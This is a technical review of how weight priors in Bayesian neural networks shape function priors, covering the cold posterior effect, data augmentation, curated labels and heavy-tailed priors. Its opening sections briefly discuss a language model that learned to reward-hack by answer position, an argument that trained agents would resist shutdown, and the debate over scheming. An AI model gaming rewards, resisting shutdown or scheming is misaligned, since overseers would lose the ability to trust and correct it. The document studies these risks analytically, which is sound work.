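# What misspecified neural network priors reveal about which goals training selects

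## How a prior on weights becomes a preference among functions and goals

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error on a small random batch of examples. The examples specify what the network should do only on the inputs they contain. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that a finite set of observations allows infinitely many general rules unless one adds assumptions. Researchers call these added assumptions, deliberate or not, the model's inductive bias.

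Even in toy cases, many functions can fit the training data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that read seven binary digits and answer 0 or 1. A network that has learned the right answers for 64 of the 128 possible inputs could still give any pattern of answers on the other 64, so 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one of these functions at random did no better than chance on the remaining inputs. Real networks did much better when the target function was simple, so something other than the data determined which of these functions they learned.

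Which function training selects depends partly on ordinary engineering choices: the bell curve from which the weights are drawn, the layout of the network, and the training method. Engineers make these choices mostly for convenience. The question is whether these choices also introduce unintended preferences among functions, and whether such preferences extend to the goals that a trained system pursues.

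Two different goals can produce the same behavior throughout training. Suppose the right answer to every question on a practice test is option A. A student who works out each answer and a student who always ticks A both get full marks, and we can tell them apart only by shuffling the answers. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes this experiment with a language model. The reward was correct on every training question, but the model still learned to choose answers by their position.

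Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution of situations used in training. A policy is a rule for acting, and it is optimal for a goal if no other policy has a higher expected score on that goal. Suppose an environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges badly from it elsewhere, and the training procedure may produce any agent that is fully capable on the training distributions. They prove a lemma that the procedure may then produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The lemma shows that this can happen, but not how probable it is. Working out the probability requires some account of how training selects among these fully capable agents, and Bayesian statistics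 offers one.

### Bayes' rule for networks

Write w for the full list of weights and D for the training data. The weight prior p(w) is a probability distribution over weights before the network sees any data. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the data, so it measures fit. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the update:

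p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator p(D) is the same for every w and only makes the probabilities sum to one.

In most applications, the prior on each weight is an independent Gaussian, a bell curve centered on zero. According to Arbel and colleagues, no theoretical evidence favors the Gaussian over other distributions, and it became the default because its mathematics is well studied. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) write in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* that practitioners often skip specifying a prior because it is hard, and use the simplest one available.

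Engineers who never think in Bayesian terms make nearly the same choice. Many of them use weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Minimizing the training error plus this penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable w given the training data under a Gaussian prior. They also draw the starting weights at random, often from a Gaussian, and Mingard and colleagues use that distribution as their weight prior.

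Nobody cares about weights for their own sake, though. What matters is the function that the network computes, and the route from one to the other is tangled. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights and leaves the function exactly as it was. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) names such symmetries as one reason why it is hard to tell what a weight prior implies about functions. To find out, one adds up the prior probability of all the weights that produce a given function f. The total is the function prior:

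P(f) = ∫ 1[N(w) = f] p(w) dw

Here N(w) is the function that the architecture computes with weights w, and the bracketed term equals 1 when that function is f and 0 otherwise. Equivalently, if we repeatedly draw weights at random from p(w) and record which function the network computes, P(f) is the long-run share of draws that give f. When outputs are continuous, any single function usually has probability zero, so we compare small ranges of functions instead. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that a weight prior "in isolation, has no meaning", because generalization depends on the distribution over functions that the prior induces.

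Bayes' rule holds for functions just as it does for weights. Take two functions f and g and divide one posterior by the other. The common denominator cancels:

P(f | D) / P(g | D) = [P(D | f) / P(D | g)] × [P(f) / P(g)]

If f and g fit the training data equally well, the first bracket equals 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Further examples on which f and g agree don't change the odds, because they multiply both likelihoods by the same factor. This is especially clear in the seven-digit networks of Mingard and colleagues, who keep only functions with zero training error. Those functions all have likelihood 1 and the rest have likelihood 0, so any differences in posterior probability among the functions they keep come from the prior.

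*Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020) also splits the posterior over functions into a likelihood and a function prior. The likelihood depends only on a function's outputs, not on the architecture or the weight prior, so all of the network's inductive bias comes from the function prior.

### Two ways to write a line

A prior on weights can create an unintended preference among functions even when the functions are just straight lines through the origin. One model writes these lines as y = wx, with a single weight. Another writes them as y = abx, with two weights that multiply, like a two-layer network with one unit in each layer. Both models can express every such line. If each weight has a standard normal prior (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), the slope also has mean 0 and variance 1 in both models, so checking only the mean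 and variance would not reveal any difference between the priors.

They are quite different. A product is small whenever either of its factors is small, so slopes near zero come up far more often in the second model. A product is also occasionally very large, when both factors are large at once. The density of the product is a known curve, a modified Bessel function, as Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, note in their study of deeper networks. It gives these probabilities:

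| Slope of the line | y = wx | y = abx |
|---|---|---|
| between −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.218 |
| between 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.048 | 0.027 |
| below −3 or above 3 | 0.003 | 0.020 |

Suppose that every training example has x = 0 and y = 0. All lines through the origin fit these data equally well, so the posterior odds between slopes are the prior odds. These odds favor a slope near 0 over a slope near 1 by about 1.6 to 1 in the first model and about 8 to 1 in the second. The difference is an unintended result of writing the slope as a product of two numbers in the second model.

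Weight decay produces a similar difference between the models. For a line of slope s, the first model's penalty is s². In the second model, the slope is the product of two weights, and the penalty is smallest when both have size √|s|, which gives 2|s|. The same setting therefore penalizes the square of the slope in one model and its absolute value in the other. The absolute-value penalty, unlike the squared one, can keep the slope at exactly zero when the data give only weak evidence for a nonzero slope.

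A flat prior on w is not neutral among the lines y = wx, because w³ could label the same lines and a distribution that is flat over w is not flat over w³. The standard remedy in statistics is Jeffreys' prior, which Arbel and colleagues cite as a prior that does not change with the labeling. It is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the data respond to each parameter. Jeffreys' prior works for y = wx but fails for y = abx, where doubling a and halving b leaves the function unchanged. Because of this redundancy, the determinant is zero everywhere and the formula gives no prior. Large networks have many such redundancies.

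### What makes a prior misspecified

An unintended preference is not always bad, but a prior is misspecified when it gives too little probability to the functions that describe the data well, or too much to others. Coulson and Wells prove that a standard prior is misspecified in this sense for a classic statistical task, estimating p unknown means from one noisy observation of each, with noise of variance 1. Their prior for the means is the random output of a deep network with independent Gaussian weights of fixed scale. No method can guarantee an expected total squared error below p in the worst case. With three or more means, the worst-case error of the estimate based on the network prior exceeds p.

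The estimate shrinks large true values too far toward zero because the prior's tails are too light. With d layers, the probability density of an observation at distance r from zero falls at least as fast as exp(−κ r^(2/d)), for some positive constant κ, so the prior gives large values almost no probability. Adding layers makes the tails heavier, but no fixed depth makes them heavy enough. Coulson and Wells fix this by putting a further prior on the scale of the output, so the problem comes from the fixed Gaussian scales, not from Bayesian networks as such.

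Other evidence that the prior is misspecified is less direct. Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, object to independent Gaussian weights partly because the weights of trained networks depend on one another and include more extreme values than a Gaussian would typically produce. But trained weights also reflect the data and the training method, so they are an imperfect guide to what the prior should have been. Another sign is that Bayesian networks often predict better from a cold posterior, which is sharpened as if the evidence had been counted more than once.

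Misspecification of this kind reduces accuracy, which developers can measure. A preference among equal-fit solutions (functions, policies or goals that score the same on the training data and differ elsewhere) can influence which one training selects without reducing any accuracy that the developers measure. If A is also the right answer to every test question, the test will not separate the two students either. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) similarly argues that many different weight priors can generalize well to test data like the training data, but the networks they produce may still differ drastically in how uncertain they are on other kinds of data. A good test score is therefore weak evidence that the prior is harmless on those other kinds of data.

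### Density, architecture and optimizer

People often use "the prior" of a network to mean any of three things that influence which function training finds: the density placed on the weights, the architecture's map from weights to functions, or the path the optimizer takes, including where it starts, how large its steps are and when it stops. Researchers can separate their effects by varying one and holding the other two fixed.

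Mingard and colleagues widened the Gaussian prior on the weights and counted which functions random networks computed. In networks with tanh units, which apply a smooth S-shaped curve, widening the Gaussian weakened the tendency toward simple functions. In networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, it made almost no difference. So whether a change in the weight prior changes the preference among functions depends on the architecture.

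The comparison of y = wx with y = abx changed the map from weights to functions but kept the density of each weight the same. The map also matters in full-sized networks. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) points out that replacing ReLU units with sigmoid units changes the distribution over functions even if every weight keeps its value. Some architectures also rule functions out. A purely convolutional layer treats all parts of an image alike, so the function prior gives zero probability to layers that treat them differently, and no amount of data can raise that probability. *Neural Redshift* (2024) proposes that each architecture is biased toward functions of a particular level of complexity, and that this bias is already visible in networks with random weights, before gradient descent could have caused it.

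The optimizer can also favor some functions over others. In the model y = abx, the error's gradient with respect to a is proportional to b, and its gradient with respect to b is proportional to a. If both weights start at 0.01, the slope at first changes about 5,000 times more slowly than it would in y = wx, and if both start at exactly zero, it never changes. A run that stops early will therefore produce a flatter line, whatever the prior.

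Training order is a sharper test, because it doesn't affect a Bayesian posterior. The product of the likelihoods is the same whichever data come first. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when agents were trained on one goal and then another, and the two goals shared a feature, reversing the stages could significantly change what the agent valued at the end. The prior density over weights and the architecture were the same in both orders, so the effect came from the path training took.

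### The inference under test

The route from a Gaussian on weights to a claim about goals has four links.

1. Choices about weights shape the function prior.
2. Training respects that prior, in the sense that it arrives at functions about as often as the Bayesian posterior would.
3. Among equal-fit solutions, the prior therefore decides.
4. Some of those solutions differ in the goals they pursue, so the prior decides among goals as well.

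The first link is nearly true by definition if "choices about weights" includes the architecture. If the phrase covers only the prior density, the link is an empirical claim, and the ReLU networks show that it can fail.

It is much less clear whether training follows the prior, because SGD moves downhill from a single starting point instead of sampling from a posterior. Mingard and colleagues found that the functions SGD reached in their small networks roughly matched the Bayesian prediction, and they cite earlier comparisons on other datasets and architectures with the same result. But they acknowledge that SGD may add useful biases of its own, and they think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from optimizer biases beyond the simplicity bias already present at the start.

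The step to equal-fit solutions follows from the odds result only if the solutions fit the data equally well. If one function has a log-likelihood advantage of 0.001 per example, a million independent examples multiply its odds by e^1000, or about 10^434. In the seven-digit networks, the prior probabilities of functions span about 38 orders of magnitude. Priors in large networks may span far more, but a small, consistent difference in fit can still outweigh a strong prior preference, so two goals that agree on 99.9% of the training data do not count as fitting it equally well.

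The last link changes the subject from functions to goals. A policy is a function from observations to actions, so a function prior covers policies without any new theory. A goal is a looser description that many policies can satisfy, and its prior probability is the sum over all of them:

P(goal) = Σ P(f), over the policies f that pursue the goal

A prior can favor a goal because a few of the policies that pursue it are very probable or because a great many are slightly probable. The trained network may not pursue any goal, however, and may only have learned habits that happen to score well. There is some evidence for goals, at least in simple game worlds. The agents in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) kept enough skill to pursue a substitute goal in levels where it diverged from the true one.

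Some arguments put a prior directly on goals rather than on weights. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines one by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about whether agents will resist being switched off. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits the training data. They can then construct new situations in which most of these reward functions favor avoiding shutdown, and they conclude that a trained agent would probably avoid it.

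Thorstad rejects the assumption. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because none appeared in training, since what it learned about theft and snakes carries over. The random learner on the seven-digit task supports the objection, since it too treated all fitting solutions as equally likely and its answers on new inputs were worthless. But the failure of a flat prior does not tell us what the true prior is, and a network that generalizes well from garden snakes to albino snakes may still have learned the wrong goal where two goals fit training equally well. The debate over scheming, in which an AI performs well in training as a means to later power, is largely a disagreement about how much prior probability goals that would lead to scheming have.

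## Cold posteriors in image and text classifiers

The best-known evidence that standard weight priors are misspecified comes from networks that classify photographs and film reviews. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that such networks predicted better from a deliberately distorted posterior than from the one Bayes' rule gives. They suspected that the Gaussian prior was the cause. Other researchers soon found ways to produce the same effect without changing the prior, and its cause is still disputed.

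### Tempering

The distortion is called tempering, and it raises the posterior to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

When the temperature T is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. When T is below 1, the posterior is called cold, and the ratios between probabilities grow. If one setting of the weights is twice as probable as another at T = 1, it is 2^10 = 1,024 times as probable at T = 0.1. As T approaches 0, the probability concentrates on the most probable weights, which training with weight decay also aims to find.

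Cooling the posterior to T = 0.1 raises the likelihood to the tenth power, as if every training example appeared ten times. It also raises the prior to the tenth power, which reduces the variance of a Gaussian prior from σ² to Tσ². Some researchers sharpen only the likelihood.

The choice matters for solutions that fit the training data equally well. Their likelihood ratio is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so the odds between them change only if the prior is sharpened too. In the earlier example of the line y = wx with training examples only at x = 0, the posterior density at slope 0 is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the density at slope 1 when T = 1. At T = 0.1 the ratio is e^5, or about 148.

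A Bayesian network predicts a new label by averaging the predictions of all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability. If the true weights were drawn from the prior and the labels were generated from the likelihood, then at T = 1 this average is exactly the probability of the new label given the data, and no other forecast has a better expected log score (the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer). So if a cold posterior reliably does better, the prior, the likelihood or the method of computing the posterior must be at fault.

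This guarantee holds on average over weights drawn from the prior, not for every distribution the network could represent. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ng, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) points out that T = 1 is not always optimal even for a well-specified model, meaning one that contains the true distribution. The prior can still make that distribution very improbable.

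### The 2020 experiments

Wenzel and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs to sort images into ten classes. They also trained a smaller text network, a CNN-LSTM, on 20,000 IMDB film reviews to label reviews as positive or negative. Each weight in both networks had an independent standard normal prior.

The posterior of such networks can't be computed exactly, so the researchers drew samples from it. Their sampler is much like SGD with momentum but adds random noise at every step. They calibrated the noise so that, in the long run, the weights visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability at the chosen temperature. They saved 27 networks from each image run and 7 from each text run, and averaged the networks' predictions.

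At temperature T = 1, the averaged image networks did worse than a single network trained by SGD. Their accuracy improved greatly at temperatures below 1/10, and even at T = 0.0001 they beat both the T = 1 posterior and SGD. The text networks did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

Cold posteriors were already common in practice. Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier papers that sampled from cold posteriors of deep networks, and in two of them the cooling was originally unintended. They knew of no published work in which a Bayesian deep network performed well at T = 1.

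The sampler simulates a particle moving over a landscape whose height is the negative log of the posterior. At a given temperature, theory predicts the distribution of the particle's momentum and the average value of a certain product of weights and gradients. When the sampler was tested, the measured values agreed with these predictions. Changing the batch size from 32 to 256 did not remove the cold posterior effect, although smaller batches add more noise.

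A further control used synthetic data. Small networks with weights drawn from the prior generated the labels, and inference used the same prior and likelihood. T = 1 should therefore perform best, and it did. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slower method with an accept-or-reject step that removes bias, gave nearly the same results. So the sampler does not create a cold posterior effect in small networks when the model is correct. But these networks had only one to three layers of ten units and were much smaller than ResNet-20.

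### What the Gaussian prior produces

Wenzel and colleagues examined which functions their prior favored by drawing weights for ResNet-20 from it and running the untrained networks on the CIFAR-10 training images. Any one network gave high probability to the same few classes for every image, but averaged over 100 draws, the ten classes were about equally likely. The prior therefore favors no particular class, but it strongly favors functions whose output depends little on the image. A second prior, which scales the variance to the size of each layer as common initialization schemes do, gave similar results.

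This is direct evidence that a prior over weights chosen for convenience can favor some functions over others in ways nobody intended. It is weaker evidence that this preference hurts predictions. A function that assigns every image to the frog class fits 50,000 varied labels very badly, so the likelihood all but eliminates it. Predictions after training depend on how the prior divides its remaining probability among functions that do fit the labels, and a hundred random draws don't show this because they include no such functions.

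Wenzel and colleagues also tried to fix the prior by changing its variance. The effect appeared at every variance they tried, and with the smallest, 0.001, the network performed poorly at all temperatures. In simpler networks, adding layers or units lowered the best temperature. That would fit a bad prior, since the prior has more influence when there are more weights per training example. They concluded that the experiments suggested the prior was a cause, though perhaps not the only one.

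### Better sampling

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) got a different answer in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using far more computation. They ran HMC on full-sized networks with 512 of Google's TPU chips. A single sample for CIFAR-10 took 70,248 steps, and each step used all 40,960 training images. The complete run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. They intended it as a reference for checking methods that need less computation, not as a practical method.

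At T = 1 their networks reached about 89.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.4% for a single SGD network and 88.5% for an ensemble of 50. On the film reviews they compared six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 had the best accuracy and the best log score, so there was no cold posterior effect.

They also found that the prior's scale mattered little. A Gaussian that was too narrow hurt performance, but widening it did much less harm, and the Bayesian average beat SGD at every width they tried. On the film reviews, a Gaussian prior gave 86.6% accuracy, a mixture of two Gaussians 86.3%, and a logistic distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails, 86.9%. They concluded that the architecture matters more than the distribution over weights for getting a useful prior over functions.

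Izmailov and colleagues found that, for most individual weights, the posterior was about as wide as the prior, so training had barely narrowed them down and the data had not simply overwhelmed the prior. They suggest another explanation. A wide Gaussian prior amounts to a belief that the true classifier is very confident, and past some width the predicted probabilities are already so close to 0 or 1 that they cannot get more extreme. The individual networks are then often overconfident, but they are wrong about different images, so their average can still be well calibrated.

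The reliability of this result depends on whether the sampler reached all the important parts of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues ran three separate chains of samples, and the chains' predictions agreed well. A standard measure of disagreement, where 1 means perfect agreement, was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. But the chains disagreed very strongly along some directions in the space of weights.

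Lucius Bushnaq objects to this in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*. The posterior is a distribution over weights, and many settings of the weights compute the same function. A sampler that moves quickly between regions of weight space could produce a plausible variety of functions while spending too little time in the largest regions, which Bushnaq expects to hold the simplest functions. Bushnaq's starting point is partly mistaken, because the HMC networks generalized worse than SGD only on corrupted images. The objection about sampling still holds, and Izmailov and colleagues say that the chains do not mix perfectly in weight space. Their result is only an estimate of what T = 1 does in a network of this size, though it is the best available.

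The cold posterior effect can occur without sampling errors. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, cite earlier work by Adlam and colleagues on Gaussian processes, whose posterior has an exact formula. Cooling helped there too when the model assumed more label noise than there was. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found the same in linear regression with more parameters than observations, where the posterior was also exact.

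### Data augmentation

If the sampler of 2020 was accurate enough, something else must separate the two sets of results. Izmailov and colleagues traced the difference on CIFAR-10 to data augmentation, the practice of randomly flipping and shifting training images so that the network sees many versions of each. Wenzel and colleagues had used it and the HMC study had not. Running the original code with and without augmentation gave these accuracies, in percent:

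| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| batch normalization, augmentation | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| batch normalization, no augmentation | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| filter response normalization, augmentation | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| filter response normalization, no augmentation | 84.3 | 80.8 |

Batch normalization rescales signals inside the network using the other images in the batch, so the likelihood of a single image is not clearly defined. Filter response normalization avoids this by treating each image separately. Cooling raised accuracy by about four points with augmentation and lowered it without augmentation, and the choice of normalization did not change this pattern.

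The film reviews are harder to explain this way, because the text network showed the effect in 2020 without augmentation. But when Izmailov and colleagues ran the original paper's code with its default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with the 81% the paper had reported. So at least part of the text result seems to depend on how the sampler was set up.

Data augmentation adds images such as flipped photographs, which provide some evidence, but less than new photographs. The standard likelihood has no rule for how much to count them, and perhaps cooling corrects for this. To test this idea, Nabarro, Ganev and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built a likelihood that handles augmented images properly. Zhang reports that the effect persisted, as do Ng and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues tried to correct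 the count by adjusting the power of the likelihood, but according to Ng and colleagues this was not enough to remove the effect either.

Augmentation can also be read as a problem with the prior. Someone who flips training images believes that a mirrored cat is still a cat. Noci and colleagues note that this belief arguably belongs in the prior, but a Gaussian prior on each weight does not encode it. If so, showing that augmentation triggers the cold posterior effect does not rule out a misspecified prior as the cause.

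The effect does not vanish completely without augmentation either. Ng and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment, tuning the sampler at each temperature for accuracy instead of for good predictions. The best temperature raised accuracy from 88.4% to 92.8% with augmentation and from 89.1% to 89.9% without it. The second gain is small but larger than the variation between their runs. In the table above, cooling without augmentation did harm, but the two experiments used different sampler settings and temperatures, so a mild benefit at one temperature and a loss at another are compatible.

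### Curated labels

Aitchison (2021), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, blames the likelihood for a different reason. The makers of image datasets discard pictures that people find hard to label. In Aitchison's model, S people label each picture independently, and it enters the dataset only if they all agree. The right likelihood for a label y is then the probability that all S of them choose it:

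p(y | x, w)^S

When S labelers agree on a label, counting all S labels gives the likelihood of a cold posterior with T = 1/S. Suppose one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.6. A single label favors the first network by 1.33 to 1, and ten unanimous labels favor it by about 18 to 1. A standard likelihood counts only one of the ten, so it treats clean labels as much weaker evidence than they are. On this account, a cold posterior is the correct Bayesian answer when every label is counted, and the Gaussian prior may not be the problem.

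Noci and colleagues tested the theory on two real curated datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Without augmentation, T = 1 was close to optimal on both, so the kind of curation these datasets went through was not enough to cause the cold posterior effect.

They then simulated stronger curation. They trained a network on part of the data, relabeled each remaining image S times by sampling from the network's predicted probabilities, and kept only the images that got the same label every time. Training on these curated images produced a cold posterior effect when the test images were curated too, but not when they were uncurated.

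The training data were curated in the same way in both tests, so the difference came from the images used for scoring. Images with unanimous labels tend to be easy, and confident predictions score well on them. The same posterior can therefore show a cold posterior effect on one test set and not on another.

### Smaller training sets

The same group tested whether the prior causes the cold posterior effect by varying the amount of training data. The log-likelihood is a sum over n training examples, while the log-prior enters only once, so the prior's relative influence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If a bad prior causes the effect, the effect should grow as n falls. Aitchison's theory predicts that the best temperature will stay the same, because discarding images at random does not change how many people labeled each remaining image.

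Noci and colleagues trained on random subsets of SVHN with between 4,096 and 32,768 images, using no augmentation and keeping the total number of sampler updates fixed. Cooling had not helped on the full dataset, but it did on the subsets, and it helped more as the subsets got smaller. They call this a strong indication that the prior is at fault.

The benefit of cooling shrinks as n grows. This is good evidence that the prior is wrong, but a wrong likelihood could also cause it. If the likelihood gives each label too little weight, the posterior is too wide, which does the most harm when there are few labels. With enough data, the posterior becomes narrow at any temperature, so cooling has less left to improve.

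In a small example, Noci and colleagues generated two clouds of points in the plane, centered on (−1, −1) and (1, 1), for which the best boundary is a straight line. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 32 points. The boundary between the classes was more complicated at T = 1 than at T = 0.01, and the cold posterior predicted better. They ask whether standard Gaussian priors give too much weight to complicated functions.

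That is nearly the opposite of what the ResNet-20 draws suggest, where the typical function was too crude to distinguish a frog from a truck. Both can be true, because the function prior depends on the architecture as well as on the Gaussian. "The Gaussian prior is misspecified" can therefore refer to different errors. A narrower prior might explain much of the toy result. Noci and colleagues cooled the prior along with the likelihood, so going to T = 0.01 cut the variance of the Gaussian by a factor of 100, and networks with smaller weights usually have smoother boundaries. For ResNet-20, however, Wenzel and colleagues had already found that no change of variance was enough.

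### Underfitting

Misspecification alone does not explain why the best posterior should be cold. Statisticians often recommend temperatures above 1 for misspecified models, which make the posterior wider. Zhang identifies a condition that must hold before cooling can help.

Let β = 1/T be the power on the likelihood, with the prior left alone, and let the training loss be −log p(D | w), averaged over the posterior. Zhang shows that

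d(average training loss) / dβ = −Var[log p(D | w)]

where the variance is also taken over the posterior. A variance is never negative, so cooling always improves the average fit to the training data, except in the useless case where the data have no influence on the posterior. If cooling improves the test score as well, then another posterior exists that is better on both training and test data. Zhang defines this as underfitting. In other words, a posterior that does not underfit cannot show a cold posterior effect.

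The result is nearly true by definition, but it rules out some explanations. A wrong prior or likelihood that makes the network overfit will produce the reverse effect, as in a linear regression example Zhang constructs, where a warm posterior performs better. The result also explains several of the other findings. Augmentation makes the posterior underfit more, and so does a likelihood that assumes noisy labels when the labels are clean. Larger training sets leave less underfitting to correct, as in the SVHN experiment.

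Zhang also proves that every cold posterior of this kind is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different model. The new likelihood is the old one raised to the power β and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one:

q(y | x, w) = p(y | x, w)^β / Σ p(y′ | x, w)^β

The rescaling has to be paid for in the prior, which picks up one factor for every training input x:

q(w) ∝ p(w) × Π Σ p(y′ | x, w)^β

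In both formulas, the sum runs over all possible labels y′ and the product runs over the training inputs. For example, if there are two possible labels and T = 1/2 (so β = 2), a network that gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 now gives about 0.94 and 0.06. Its factor in the new prior is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while an undecided network's is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The new prior therefore favors networks that are confident on the training inputs, whether or not their predictions are correct.

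Zhang concludes from this that cooling is a legitimate way to find a better-specified model. The argument has a gap, because the proof covers the distribution over weights, but the cooled networks in the experiments still made predictions with the old likelihood. A consistent Bayesian would use the new one. Ng and colleagues compared the two and found that the new likelihood usually predicted better on three regression tasks and on handwritten digits, but not on CIFAR-10, the dataset that started the dispute.

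### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled on a single cause of cold posteriors. Noci and colleagues concluded in 2021 that they probably have many causes. They added that augmentation, batch normalization and standard initializations were all developed for networks trained by SGD, so it would not be surprising if a posterior improved as it got closer to such a network.

Ng and colleagues estimate the temperature from the data, fitting it together with the weights by maximum likelihood. Their method is roughly as accurate as searching over many temperatures and takes about a ninth of the computation. They see no need to "fix" the effect by finding a prior for which T = 1 is best. That is reasonable if the aim is good predictions, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with the original prior.

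Others still suspect the prior. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports a cold posterior effect in Bayesian Q-learning, where a network learns to estimate the future reward of each available action, and attributes the effect to misspecified priors. Across five temperatures, with 50 runs at each, colder posteriors earned higher scores in a set of small arcade games. Game scores are a less direct measure than test accuracy, though, because the width of the posterior also affects how the agent explores. Arnstad and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as a challenge to both inference methods and priors.

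The evidence suggests that augmentation accounts for most of the large effect that Wenzel and colleagues saw in image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Inaccurate sampling may have contributed to the text result, but it cannot be the general explanation because the effect also occurs with exact posteriors. Without augmentation, the effect in image classifiers is small on the full datasets and grows when training data are scarce, which is when a bad prior would do the most harm.

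### What the best temperature can reveal about a prior

A cold posterior effect is evidence that something in the model or the computation is wrong for the task. It cannot show that the prior is at fault because, as Zhang's rewriting shows, the same cold posterior results from combining one change to the likelihood with another to the prior. A test of the prior has to vary the prior while keeping the likelihood, sampler and test set the same. The experiments on variance did this and found no simple fix, but they covered only one family of priors, which does not include heavy-tailed or correlated priors.

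A best temperature of 1 does not show that the prior is well specified either. Researchers pick the best temperature by test score, which can't show whether the prior favors one function over another when both agree on every training and test image. For example, the HMC networks of Izmailov and colleagues beat SGD at T = 1 on ordinary test images but did surprisingly badly on corrupted ones.

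## Replacing the Gaussian prior

Whatever its variance, an independent Gaussian prior makes extremely large weights very improbable and allows no relation between neighboring weights. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2021) tried priors without these limits. It is hard to know in advance how a network's weights should be distributed, so they first looked at the weights SGD finds when it minimizes the training error alone, with no weight decay.

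### Weights after ordinary training

They trained two small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One was fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The other was convolutional, meaning that it slid small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. In both networks the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, with more very large values. A Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as exp(−|w|/b), fit the tails reasonably well. If both distributions have variance 1, a weight larger than 4 in absolute value has probability 0.00006 under the Gaussian and 0.0035 under the Laplace, about 55 times as much.

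In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the weights were somewhat heavy-tailed in the early layers and nearly Gaussian in the later ones. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that early filters respond to small areas, so they have a few large weights inside that area and many weights near zero outside it.

The weights within a convolutional filter were also related. In the 3 × 3 filters, adjacent weights tended to be similar, while distant ones were less correlated or even negatively correlated. ResNet-20 showed correlations in every layer, and they were stronger in later layers. Fortuin and colleagues turned this into a Gaussian prior in which two weights of the same filter, at distance d on the grid, have covariance

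σ² exp(−d/λ)

With σ and λ both set to 1, the correlation is 0.37 between adjacent weights in a filter and 0.06 between weights at opposite corners. Weights in different filters are independent.

The correlated prior favors filters that respond more strongly to smooth patches than to checkered ones. When all nine pixels in a patch equal 1, a filter's response is the sum of its nine weights. This response has variance 9 if the weights are independent with variance 1, and variance 25 under the correlated prior. For a checkerboard of +1 and −1, the variance is still 9 with independent weights but only about 4 with correlated ones. The independent Gaussian therefore doesn't favor either kind of patch. Neighboring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the correlated prior's preference for smooth patches seems sensible.

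Copying a prior from trained weights is somewhat circular. Fortuin and colleagues liken their method to a standard statistical procedure that alternates between inferring the weights under a prior and refitting the prior to those weights. They did one round of this by hand and took only the general shape of the distribution from it. But earlier work that they cite found that SGD can itself produce heavy tails, so a prior modeled on SGD's weights may carry SGD's biases into the Bayesian network. Arnstad and colleagues ask whether a prior should reinforce the heavy tails or counteract them, and think the answer depends on the inductive bias one wants.

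### Results by architecture

To compare the priors, Fortuin and colleagues used a sampler based on the one from the original cold posterior experiments. Each chain made 2,700 passes through the data, in 60 cycles of 45 passes. They saved the network after each of the last five passes of every cycle. This gave 300 networks per chain, of which they discarded the first 50. They ran five chains for every combination of dataset, architecture, prior and temperature.

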